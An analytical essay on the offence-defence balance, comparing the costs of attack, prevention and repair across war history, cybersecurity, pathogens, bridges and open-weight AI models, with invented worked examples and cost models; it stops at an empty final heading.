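# Defence-favoured and offence-favoured technology: the cost of attack and repair in biosecurity, infrastructure and open AI

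## Attack, defence and repair: the argument in outline

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack, for a given aim, kind of conflict and set of actors. New technology can shift this balance. A technology is defence-favoured if, once both sides have it, protection becomes easier relative to harm, and offence-favoured if the reverse happens. Barbed wire favours defence because it slows attackers crossing a field far more than it slows the defenders waiting on the other side. A cheap machine for assembling dangerous viruses would favour attack, because a handful of people could use it to start outbreaks, while owning one would do little to help anyone trying to stop them.

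Wide access is safer for defence-favoured tools than for offence-favoured ones. A widely available tool reaches both people who want to protect things and people who want to break them, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart in advance. If the tool favours defence, malicious users can do only limited damage, because many of their targets have become harder to hurt. If it favours attack, wide access increases the threat faster than defenders can respond. Some people therefore want to speed up defence-favoured technology deliberately, a proposal called defensive acceleration.

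The argument is simple but hard to apply. People disagree about whether a particular tool favours attack or defence, and the answer can change from one target to the next. The number of people able to mount an attack also matters, because a city has to worry about the most malicious of them. A tool can therefore make the city less safe by bringing an attack within reach of thousands of amateurs, even if it does not change the cost for an expert.

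### A pathogen and a bridge

Suppose someone releases an engineered pathogen, a microbe altered to spread more easily or kill more often. The attacker pays to cause the first infections, but the pathogen then copies itself inside the people it infects, who spread it at no further cost to the attacker. If each infected person infects two more, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. Researchers can send a vaccine's design around the world in seconds, but the vaccine does not copy itself, so a factory has to fill every vial and a nurse has to give every injection. The defenders' costs grow with the number of people they must reach, while the attacker's hardly grow. Delay makes matters worse, because the outbreak keeps growing while the factory makes the first doses.

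A bridge over a wide river can take years to plan and build, and explosives can bring down a span in minutes. This difference in speed favours the attacker, but the damage does not spread to other bridges. An attacker who wants to destroy ten bridges has to take explosives to each one and risk arrest each time. Meanwhile, drivers take another crossing or engineers lay a temporary span. Detours and lost trade cost money every day until the bridge is repaired, but the damage itself does not grow, so the repair crew knows how much work it has to do.

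### An idea from the study of war

Scholars of international relations developed this vocabulary to explain wars between states. An anthology whose contents Harvard's Belfer Center has published opens with two texts as the theory's foundations: George Quester's book *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) and Robert Jervis's article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself tend to make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence, because a frightened state may then do best to strike first. When defence has the advantage, several states can fortify themselves at once without alarming each other much.

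Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, used "offence" narrowly to mean taking and holding territory, as distinct from attacks that do not seize ground. He thought conquest was almost never easier than defence, so by "offense dominant" he meant only that conquest was easier than usual. In this sense, a new weapon can favour attack by shifting the balance towards it, even if the defender still has the advantage.

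Leaders can misjudge the balance between attack and defence, and the standard example is Europe before 1914. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, which Europeans increasingly failed to see. Every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected the war to be a "brief storm". Soldiers and politicians largely overlooked the evidence of the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, where the new weapons had helped defenders.

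Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that better firearms must strengthen the attack, and Van Evera reproduces his calculation. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the surplus rises to 10,000. Foch's subtraction is correct, but the ratio of fire is two to one in both cases, and the defenders' fire has risen from 1,000 bullets a minute to 10,000. The attackers have to walk through that fire, while the defenders can lie behind cover. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw financier who wrote on the future of war, reasoned better. He held that modern rifles and artillery had made the last few hundred yards before the enemy too deadly to cross, as History Today describes in *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, and he forecast "a great war of entrenchments".

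Historians dispute how much of this was ignorance. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, commanders knew all about the defensive power of the new weapons, but they believed that no economy could stand a prolonged war and saw attack as the only way to keep it short. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and provoked it anyway, in order to dominate the continent. If Lieber is right, the error was much less widespread than the older account suggests, at least in Berlin, though Foch's arithmetic was still wrong. If the commanders did understand their weapons, the case is in one respect more discouraging, because they attacked even though they knew how strong the defence was.

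Writers on computer security later borrowed the idea, and others have since applied it to biology and AI. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts criminals, terrorists, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders as attackers, as well as states, and the targets range from defence ministries to schools and small firms. An old rule of thumb holds that an invading army needs three times the defender's strength, but many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though Lohn finds no consensus. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage there and nine for a defensive one, asked how AI would affect each, and concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer".

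The aim of an attack often differs as well. A conqueror has to hold what he takes, so he must sooner or later defend it. Someone who locks up a hospital's records for ransom, or releases a pathogen, only has to do damage and need not hold anything. How much it takes to repair the damage is therefore central here, though it is a side issue in a theory of conquest.

### One tool, two uses

Most of the technologies in dispute are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can be used to protect or to harm. A laboratory method that helps a vaccine designer understand a virus may help somebody else alter it. In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,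 2026).

Attackers and defenders can use exactly the same tool. A vulnerability scanner, for example, is a program that searches software for flaws an intruder could use to get in. The software's owner can use the resulting list to fix the flaws, while an intruder who runs the scanner on the same code gets the same list and can use it to break in.

The work that follows differs for attacker and defender. An intruder may need only one critical flaw, whereas the owner has to find and patch all of them to be secure. This is the usual argument that such tools favour attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also gives the opposing argument, that an intruder usually has to take several steps to complete an attack, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. Test results do not settle the question. In a challenge for AI security tools held by DARPA, the research agency of the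 US defence department, automated search found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and automated repair patched 61 per cent. That is an impressive amount of patching, but it leaves about one planted flaw in six that the tools could find and did not fix, and an attacker with the same tools could find those too.

Whether the scanner favours defence therefore depends a good deal on who runs it first and how quickly a fix reaches the machines that need it. A defender may easily fix a flaw in a web browser that updates itself overnight, but struggle to fix the same flaw in an ageing hospital device that people are afraid to switch off.

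A technology can also favour defence while defenders are losing. The term "defence-favoured" describes relative costs once both sides have the technology, which analysts can express as a ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. Who is winning depends on what people have bought, installed and kept running, so even an excellent defensive tool does not help defenders who lack it. In the extreme case, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats as trivial, an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. In a milder and common case, organisations with little money and old computer systems cannot absorb the AI defences that exist, while their attackers have AI to help them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) extends this case to whole countries.

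Defenders can also do well in a field where the technology favours attack, at least until the number of willing attackers rises. Destroying a bridge costs much less than building one, yet most bridges are unguarded and unharmed, largely because few people want to destroy them and the police look for those who do.

### Open-weight models

Access is an especially pressing question for AI models because some developers publish the models' weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that the common label "open source" usually does not fit such models, since most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data. Meta also attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models. With a closed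 model, the developer keeps the weights and users send in requests, so the developer can watch for misuse and refuse or cut off a customer.

Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. Websites that host models can take one down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Repair is harder too, because the owners of downloaded copies install a corrected version only if they choose to, whereas the operator of a closed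 model can fix a flaw once for every user.

The same freedom is useful to defenders. A bank or a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending sensitive data to anyone, and can adapt it to look for weaknesses in its own software or to respond to a break-in. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of open release. They also note that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so attackers and defenders who can download such a model may not be able to use it. For the most capable open models, they expect the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

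Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, an ability to patch software or break into it that first appears behind a company's controls will soon be available in models anyone can download. Defenders who get early access have until then to prepare.

Whether to release an open-weight model can't be settled by asking if it favours attack or defence overall, because the balance may differ between fields. The same weights might help a programmer close a security hole and help someone else modify a virus. The speed of an attack is also a poor guide to the work of repair. Destroying a bridge and releasing a pathogen are both quick, but rebuilding the bridge takes a fixed amount of work, while the work of containing the pathogen grows even as a health service responds.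 What makes repair cheaper or more expensive than attack?

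## How to compare the cost of attack with the cost of defence and repair

The simplest comparison is to divide what the attacker spends by what the defender spends. Sean Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, defined the offence-defence balance this way in 1995. If a state has to invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favours the defender.

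In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) imagined a way to measure the cost of attack relative to defence. Every year the US Army would stage the same battle at its training centre in the Californian desert. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander's budget would rise until he won a set share of the battles, which could be 70, 90 or 100 per cent but would have to stay the same from year to year. Lynn-Jones compared the result to a consumer price index, which is somewhat arbitrary but still shows a trend. He admitted that the exercise would hold constant things that vary in real wars, such as political and military skill.

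A fixed ratio assumes that if $3 million spent on attack is just enough to beat $1 million spent on defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. This may be false, because the defender's second million might close the gap the attacker meant to use. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, avoid the problem by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their ratio describes one level of defence and can be different at another.

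Under both definitions, success is still all or nothing, and certain once the attacker has spent enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption too. They start from a function, F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect if he spends A and the defender spends D. Success might mean the probability of winning or the area of land he captures. Spending might mean dollars, armoured divisions or the welfare a country gives up to pay for them.

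They derive two measures from this function. For ratio-for-success, the analyst chooses a level of success, finds the smallest A that achieves it, and divides D by that A. For success-from-a-ratio, the analyst chooses a ratio of spending, such as a defender spending twice as much as the attacker, and works out how well the attacker does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the attacker's chance of success is A/(A + 3D), where A is the attacker's spending and D is the defender's. If the defender spends $1 million, spending the same amount gives the attacker a 25% chance of success. The attacker needs $3 million for a 50% chance and $27 million for a 90% chance. The same conflict can therefore have a cost ratio of 3 or 27, depending on how sure the attacker wants to be. With this formula, doubling both budgets leaves the ratio for a given chance of success unchanged, as Lynn-Jones's definition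 requires, but with other formulas the ratio shifts as both sides spend more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also invert the ratio, dividing the defender's spending by the attacker's. A rising number then means a shift towards attack, and the even-chance case is one third instead of three. All the ratios below divide the attacker's spending by the defender's, so a number above 1 means defence has the advantage.

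### Four different costs

"The cost of defence" can mean three different things. Prevention cost is what the defender spends beforehand to make an attack fail. Repair cost is what the defender spends afterwards to restore what the attacker damaged. Outage cost is the loss while systems are down, such as missed trade or cancelled operations, and it grows every day until the repair is finished. People who argue about the balance between attack and defence often merge some of these costs with each other or with the attacker's own spending.

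Two researchers disagree about whether Stuxnet cost the attackers or the defender more. Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, estimated that it cost the attackers $4.7 million and Iran $34.3 million, a ratio of attackers' cost to Iran's of about 0.14. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimated that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions, a ratio of roughly 10.

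Malone's figure for Iran is a rough estimate of its yearly spending on all nuclear security, including physical protection. He estimated Iran's nuclear budget and applied the share that the American nuclear agency spends on security. His figure for the attackers covers ten specialists for four years, their computing, one test centrifuge and an extra 25% for secrecy, but it leaves out spying. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, considers intelligence the main expense of the operation, because engineers seldom store on computers the detailed knowledge needed to sabotage centrifuges, and somebody had to collect it on the ground. Her figure for the attack is therefore more believable than his, though she offers it only as an order of magnitude.

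Malone's other case is the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which attackers flooded the websites of the government, banks and newspapers with traffic for weeks. He estimated that the attackers paid $72,000 to rent the hijacked computers that sent it, while the defenders spent $30.5 million, or $424 for every dollar of attack. But the $30.5 million is a year's computer security for the government, two banks and three news services, which he inferred largely from American spending habits. Estonia would have spent that money anyway, and it bought protection against many other threats, so the ratio doesn't show how much it cost to stop this attack. It doesn't measure the damage either, because the $30.5 million excludes the cost of getting the websites working again and the business that the banks lost.

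### A worked example

It is better to compare what one successful attack costs each side. If an attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who can keep trying pays *a/p* per success on average. The victim pays *r* for repair and loses *l* for each of the *T* days the service is down, a total of *r + l × T*.

Suppose saboteurs attack a pumping station (all figures are invented). Each attempt costs them $100,000, and half succeed. The owner needs $2 million and 30 days to repair the station, and each day without it costs $200,000. If the owner keeps spare parts in a warehouse, the repair costs $1 million and takes three days.

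| | No spare parts | Spare parts in store |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cost per success (*a/p*) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Repair (*r*) | $2 million | $1 million |
| Loss during the outage (*l × T*) | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Repair plus loss | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Attacker's cost per day of outage | about $6,700 | about $67,000 |

The spare parts move the ratio from 1:40 to 1:8. Attack is still much cheaper, but the owner saves $6.4 million per successful attack, including $5.4 million from the shorter outage. The owner has to pay for the parts before any attack, so their cost counts too. If the chance of a successful attack is one in ten each year, the parts are worth up to $640,000 a year.

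The daily loss is often smaller than it first appears, because people find substitutes. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* illustrates this with oil. If the price rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer can avoid paying $200 by using $150 of vegetable oil instead. Similarly, when a bridge is broken, a driver loses the cost of the detour, which is usually far less than the value of the journey.

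The least certain number in the example is *p*. Slayton notes that intruders rarely reveal their dead ends, which are part of the cost of an attack. She once asked an organiser of a cyber defence exercise run by the US National Security Agency how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers did not count, because recording each attempt would have distracted the people making them. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, is more hopeful because he thinks that enough breaches become public for systematic analysis and that war games can supply more data. Slayton replies that companies and states hide many breaches, and that the people who run such games do not think they resemble real attacks. Her doubt about war games would also apply to Lynn-Jones's battle in the desert.

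This uncertainty can change the answer. The two sides' costs are equal if one attempt in sixteen succeeds when the owner has spare parts in store, but only if one in eighty succeeds when the owner has none. An owner can therefore bring the ratio above 1 by combining moderate security with fast repair, without making the station close to impregnable.

Even then, the ratio only describes how much damage a given budget can do. The saboteurs do not receive the $8 million, so whether they attack depends on what the damage is worth to them. Slayton wants the balance to include this, by comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's. She estimates that both sides in the Stuxnet affair valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so a cost in the millions probably mattered little to either. Fast repair also makes an attack less worthwhile, because a saboteur who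 wants a long outage has to pay ten times as much for each day of it once the owner has spare parts.

### Paying everywhere or only where an attack succeeds

Repair has another advantage when there are many targets. A defender has to buy prevention at every site, because it can't know in advance which one an attacker will choose, but it needs repair only where an attack succeeds. One stock of parts and one trained crew can therefore serve all the sites, pooling the risk as insurance does.

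Suppose the owner has 100 pumping stations and could guard each one for $300,000 a year. The guards would cost $30 million a year even if nobody attacked. Five sets of spare parts might instead cost $1 million a year to store and maintain. If saboteurs succeed at two stations in a year, repairs and losses add $3.2 million, for a total of $4.2 million. Even if the guards stopped every attack, guarding every station would be cheaper only if there would otherwise be more than eighteen successful attacks a year.

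If the owner guards only some of the stations, saboteurs can attack the others. Guarding one station therefore raises the cost of an attack only to that of attacking the next cheapest station. Spare parts don't shift the attack elsewhere, because they are equally useful at any station.

Pooling spare parts works only if the stations use the same parts and the attacks do not all come at once. If saboteurs destroy ten stations in one night, the five sets of parts restore five of them at a total cost of $8 million, while the other five are out of action for a month at a cost of $40 million. Guards would have cost the owner less that year.

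### When repair fails

Repair works best when the damage does not spread before the crew arrives, as with a bridge or a pumping station. If it does spread, the job gets larger the later the crew starts.

Suppose a worm has infected 100 of a large company's computers, and the number grows by a tenth each day if nobody cleans them. The company's technicians can clean twelve a day. If they start at once, the worm infects ten more computers on the first day while they clean twelve, and they finish in about nineteen days. If they start a week later, they face 195 infected computers and about twenty new infections a day, so they fall further behind every day even though they work just as fast. A short delay can therefore decide whether repair removes damage faster than the damage grows.

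Damage that spreads also changes the attacker's side of the comparison. In the example above, saboteurs pay $200,000 for each pumping station they wreck, no matter how many they have already wrecked. With a contagious pathogen, the attack cost per victim falls as the outbreak grows, so any ratio of attack cost to damage is accurate only for the day it is calculated.

Some damage cannot be undone by any amount of spending on repair. Restoring a hospital's records from a backup does not bring back a patient who died because the doctors could not read them. A company's secrets remain exposed even after it replaces the computers that a spy broke into. Harm can also be irreversible without spreading, as when a bridge collapses and kills people, even though engineers can rebuild the bridge. Prevention is the only defence against irreversible harm, however cheap the rest of the damage is to repair.

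Repair can also fail because attacks come faster than crews can work, even if the damage doesn't spread. A crew that needs 30 days to repair a station can repair about twelve a year. If each successful attack costs $200,000, saboteurs who spend more than about $2.4 million a year can wreck stations faster than the crew restores them. Stations then queue for repair, so outages get longer and losses rise. If spare parts cut the repair time to three days, the same crew can repair about 120 stations a year, and saboteurs would have to spend more than about $24 million a year to outpace it.

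### Is the concept too vague?

Jack Levy argued in "The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology" (1984) that the idea of an offence-defence balance was too vague and too broad to be useful for theory. A good deal of later work supports his complaint. Slayton finds three different meanings in writing about cyberspace alone: the relative cost of attack and defence, how much each side gains for its effort, and the advantage of moving first. This is partly why the arguments Lohn collected on both sides of the cyberspace debate are hard to combine.

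Van Evera uses a broader definition of the balance, which includes military technology, doctrine, geography, alliances and the popularity of governments, and treats the total as the feasibility of conquest. Critics whom Lynn-Jones cites object that nobody can measure such a mixture, and that it makes the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, close to true by definition. Other critics object that Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower ratio mixes up the balance with the two sides' power and skill.

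Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, defends the concept of an offence-defence balance, arguing that a state's chance of getting what it wants by aggression depends on current military technology and the geography in which its forces would use it. Lynn-Jones had also defended the concept, but by 2001 he thought scholars should stop trying to define a single balance and accept that they had several theories, each with its own measure.

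Levy's objection is strong against sweeping statements such as "cyberspace favours attack", but much weaker when the question names the attacker, the target, the aim and the existing level of defence. Slayton likewise holds that analysts can assess the balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Nobody can say what it costs to attack "infrastructure", but an engineer could estimate what it costs to put a particular pumping station out of action for a week. That estimate may still be several times too high or too low, which matters little when the cost ratio is 1:40 but a great deal when it is close to 1.

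### Two balances for every pair

A more recent objection is that even a single pair of opponents has two balances, because either could attack. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct makes this argument with two invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends on defence, so the ratio of attack to defence spending is 3:1. To seize half of Countryland, which is exposed, Nationplace needs to spend only a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get 1:2. Because the result is below 1, it concludes that both countries have a reason to attack, although Nationplace is easy to defend.

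When Countryland attacks Nationplace, it has to spend $3 for every dollar Nationplace spends on defence. When Nationplace attacks, Countryland has to spend $6 on defence for every dollar Nationplace spends on the attack. Each country's money therefore goes twice as far in attack as in defence.

The ratios leave out absolute costs, so this does not quite show that both would choose to attack. Suppose Nationplace could defend itself for $1 billion, while invading Countryland would cost it $10 billion. Countryland would then need $3 billion to attack and $60 billion to defend itself. Both ratios are the same as before, and Countryland is still tempted to strike first. But Nationplace can defend itself for a tenth of the cost of an invasion, so a government that mainly wanted safety would not attack. The product of 1:2 is a fair sign that the pair as a whole leans towards attack, but it cannot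 show which country would attack.

The essay is more convincing when it adds a third country. Countryland builds impenetrable walls, which raise the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1 and the product to 3:1, so both rivals now do better to defend. Another neighbour, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so they make a worse war more likely while reducing the risk of the original one. An analysis of only the first two countries would miss this effect.

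Very little of this applies to a lone terrorist with a pathogen. He has no territory or population to protect, so there is no sensible figure for the cost of his defence. The police can try to catch him first, and one could count his efforts to hide as a kind of defence. But he is not planning his attack because he fears an attack by the police, and they cannot reassure him by promising to leave him alone, so the mutual fear that makes the second balance matter between states is missing. The essay accepts that the defenders are always the same people in such cases, but does not extend this to rival states or a well-resourced terrorist group. A city worried about lone attackers can use one ratio if it also estimates how many people might be willing and able to bear the cost of an attack.

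## Why equal spending can favour attack at first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both double their spending, the two increases often do not cancel out. In the conflicts they modelled, growth in spending on both sides helps the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The pattern comes from gaps in the defence. An attack surface is all the points or methods through which an attack could succeed. A defender with little money covers only a few of these, and the attacker can look for the others. With enough money, the defender reaches saturation, where it fully covers every point. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can go round the half wall. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian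 border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of that when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

AI can multiply the work that attackers and defenders do, for instance by searching more code for flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the effects of such growth are easier to forecast than those of a new kind of weapon. A new weapon usually requires new tactics, which both sides must work out partly by trial and error.

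### Ten flaws in a program

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the people who could patch it have not. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A, the defender puts in effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The model assumes the two sides search independently, so this is also the share of the attacker's finds that remain unpatched. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are as follows.

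| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Until effort reaches 5, the attacker gains more from finding extra flaws than he loses to the defender's extra patches, but after that he loses more.

The attack-to-defence cost ratio also changes direction at that point. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 if the defender puts in 1, 2 if the defender puts in 5, and 10 if the defender puts in 9. The ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and then rises back to 1.1. If the defender's effort exceeds 9, the attacker cannot expect even one zero-day, however much he spends.

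These averages may make the defender look safer than it is, because a single flaw is sometimes enough for a break-in. If each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws at random, the chance that the attacker has at least one the defender missed is 44 in 45. The chance is the same if each side finds only two, and it is still 90% if each finds nine. When an intruder needs just one flaw, equal growth in effort makes little difference until the defender's search is nearly complete. If the intruder has to combine several flaws, the chance of a break-in drops sooner.

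All this assumes that companies actually invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out.

### An army on a long border

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model describes a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly along the border. The attacker masses its soldiers at a few points, as densely as it can without them getting in one another's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must heavily outnumber them wherever it wants to break through.

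Suppose the border has ten sectors, each with room for 1,000 soldiers a side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender he overcomes because the defenders have cover. If both armies have 1,000 soldiers, the defender has 100 in each sector. The attacker sends his whole army into one sector, loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through. If both have 3,000, the defender has 300 in each sector. The attacker fills three sectors, loses 600 soldiers in each and gets 1,200 through in total. If both have 5,000, the defender has 500 in each sector, which is enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who fit there. Nobody gets through, even though the defender has filled only half the border.

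Thin German defences helped the Allies when they landed in Normandy in 1944. Allied deception had made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies outnumbered them on the beaches they chose. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. With far fewer on both sides, the Allies might have landed too small a force to achieve their aims inland. A much more detailed model from 1991, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that as armies grow, the attacker benefits first and then the defender.

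### Four conditions, and why missiles fail one

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise without them:

- Full coverage of any one point stops almost any attack there.
- At some level of spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level, at least one gap remains through which an attack is likely to do significant damage.
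- Overall success depends on local successes. It is close to zero if the attack fails everywhere, and significant if the attack succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the condition that the defender can cover every point. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a warship, which fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that gets past hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

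E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile (P), and a missile that gets through has an 80% chance of hitting the ship (Q). With these invented figures, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 2.4 hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce 24. The same share of missiles gets through, but a single ship takes ten times as many hits. Using two interceptors per missile lowers the average to about 0.7 hits from ten missiles. Keeping it that low against a hundred missiles takes four per missile, or 400 interceptors instead of 20.

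The formula would no longer apply if the ship could put enough interceptors in the air to block every path to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy each other. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that drone swarms will eventually favour the defender.

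### Vaccines, barriers and bridges

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work and do not discuss bridges. Applying their conditions to these cases extends their argument, and the extension rests on reasoning rather than a worked-out model.

If defenders make one vaccine for each pathogen, the attack surface is every pathogen that somebody could release. A good vaccine can stop the pathogen it was designed for even if some people don't get it, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Covering every pathogen is much harder, because each vaccine needs its own tests, production and injections, and an attacker who knows which vaccines exist can try to alter a microbe to escape them.

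A gap is also more dangerous here than in the software model, which treats ten zero-days as ten times as bad as one, because a single pathogen without a vaccine can cause a pandemic. If both sides get better at working with pathogens, the attacker probably gains as long as vaccines are the only defence, and the defenders may never reach the point where the advantage shifts to them.

General barriers such as respirators and cleaned air might reach the stage where equal spending favours defence, because they block a route into the body whichever microbe uses it. There are few such routes compared with the number of possible pathogens.

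Guarding every bridge would cost a government far more than the threat justifies, so it can guard only the most important ones, which leaves the others exposed. Unguarded bridges are often less valuable to an attacker than they look, because destroying one may achieve very little if drivers have another crossing nearby. The spare crossing does not protect the first bridge, but an attacker may have to destroy both to cut off a town.

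The models also leave out repair, which is a serious omission for bridges, where crews and parts can be pooled. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has only one round. They expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but have not studied this in depth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) does include repair, with one rate for finding a flaw before a break-in and another for repairing the system afterwards. In that model, the attacker also sees what the defender has invested before deciding how hard to search, so the two sides have no reason to spend equally.

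### Do defenders find the flaws that attackers find?

Defenders benefit from the later part of the curve only if they can find a large share of all the flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that they find too few to make much difference. He grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and checked whether people found fewer from each group over time, as they would if the supply were running out. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he analysed the data in a way that exaggerated the decline, half of the flaws were still undiscovered after about two and a half years. He concluded that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find.

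This is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model if the number of flaws is very large. With 10,000 flaws and an effort of 100 on each side, the attacker can expect 99 zero-days. If both sides double their effort, he can expect 196. The defender's work eliminates few of the attacker's zero-days because the two sides almost never find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), which they considered the most sophisticated study of the question, supports Rescorla but is not conclusive.

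Rescorla's conclusion depends on people finding flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon replied on a mailing list in June 2004 that experience had taught him the opposite, and that others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) answered that the extent of independent rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside finders between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) were reported independently by at least two people before the patch came out. Ozment considers this an underestimate, since Microsoft may not have credited every repeat discovery. He suggests that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and search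 the same small security-critical parts of a program, and because many people look for more flaws of a new type once somebody discovers it.

Such overlap helps the defender. If each side independently finds five of ten flaws, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days, but he gets none if both sides search in exactly the same order. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might increase the overlap, and that this could offset the attacker's early advantage.

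AI tools seem to have made it more common for several people to find the same bug. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, says that two people now report the same bug "on a daily basis", which never used to happen (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public, because several researchers often find it on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames the duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

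These duplicates are good evidence that different people's tools find the same flaws, but poor evidence that few flaws remain. The tools may all be finding the same easy flaws and missing thousands of others that an attacker with a different or better tool could find. In the model, a flaw is also harmless once both sides know about it, but in practice an attacker can use it until the owner installs a patch. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, says that duplicate reports reach the kernel developers within the few days they need to merge a fix. An attacker with the same tools could also find the flaw in that time.

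### When new flaws keep arriving

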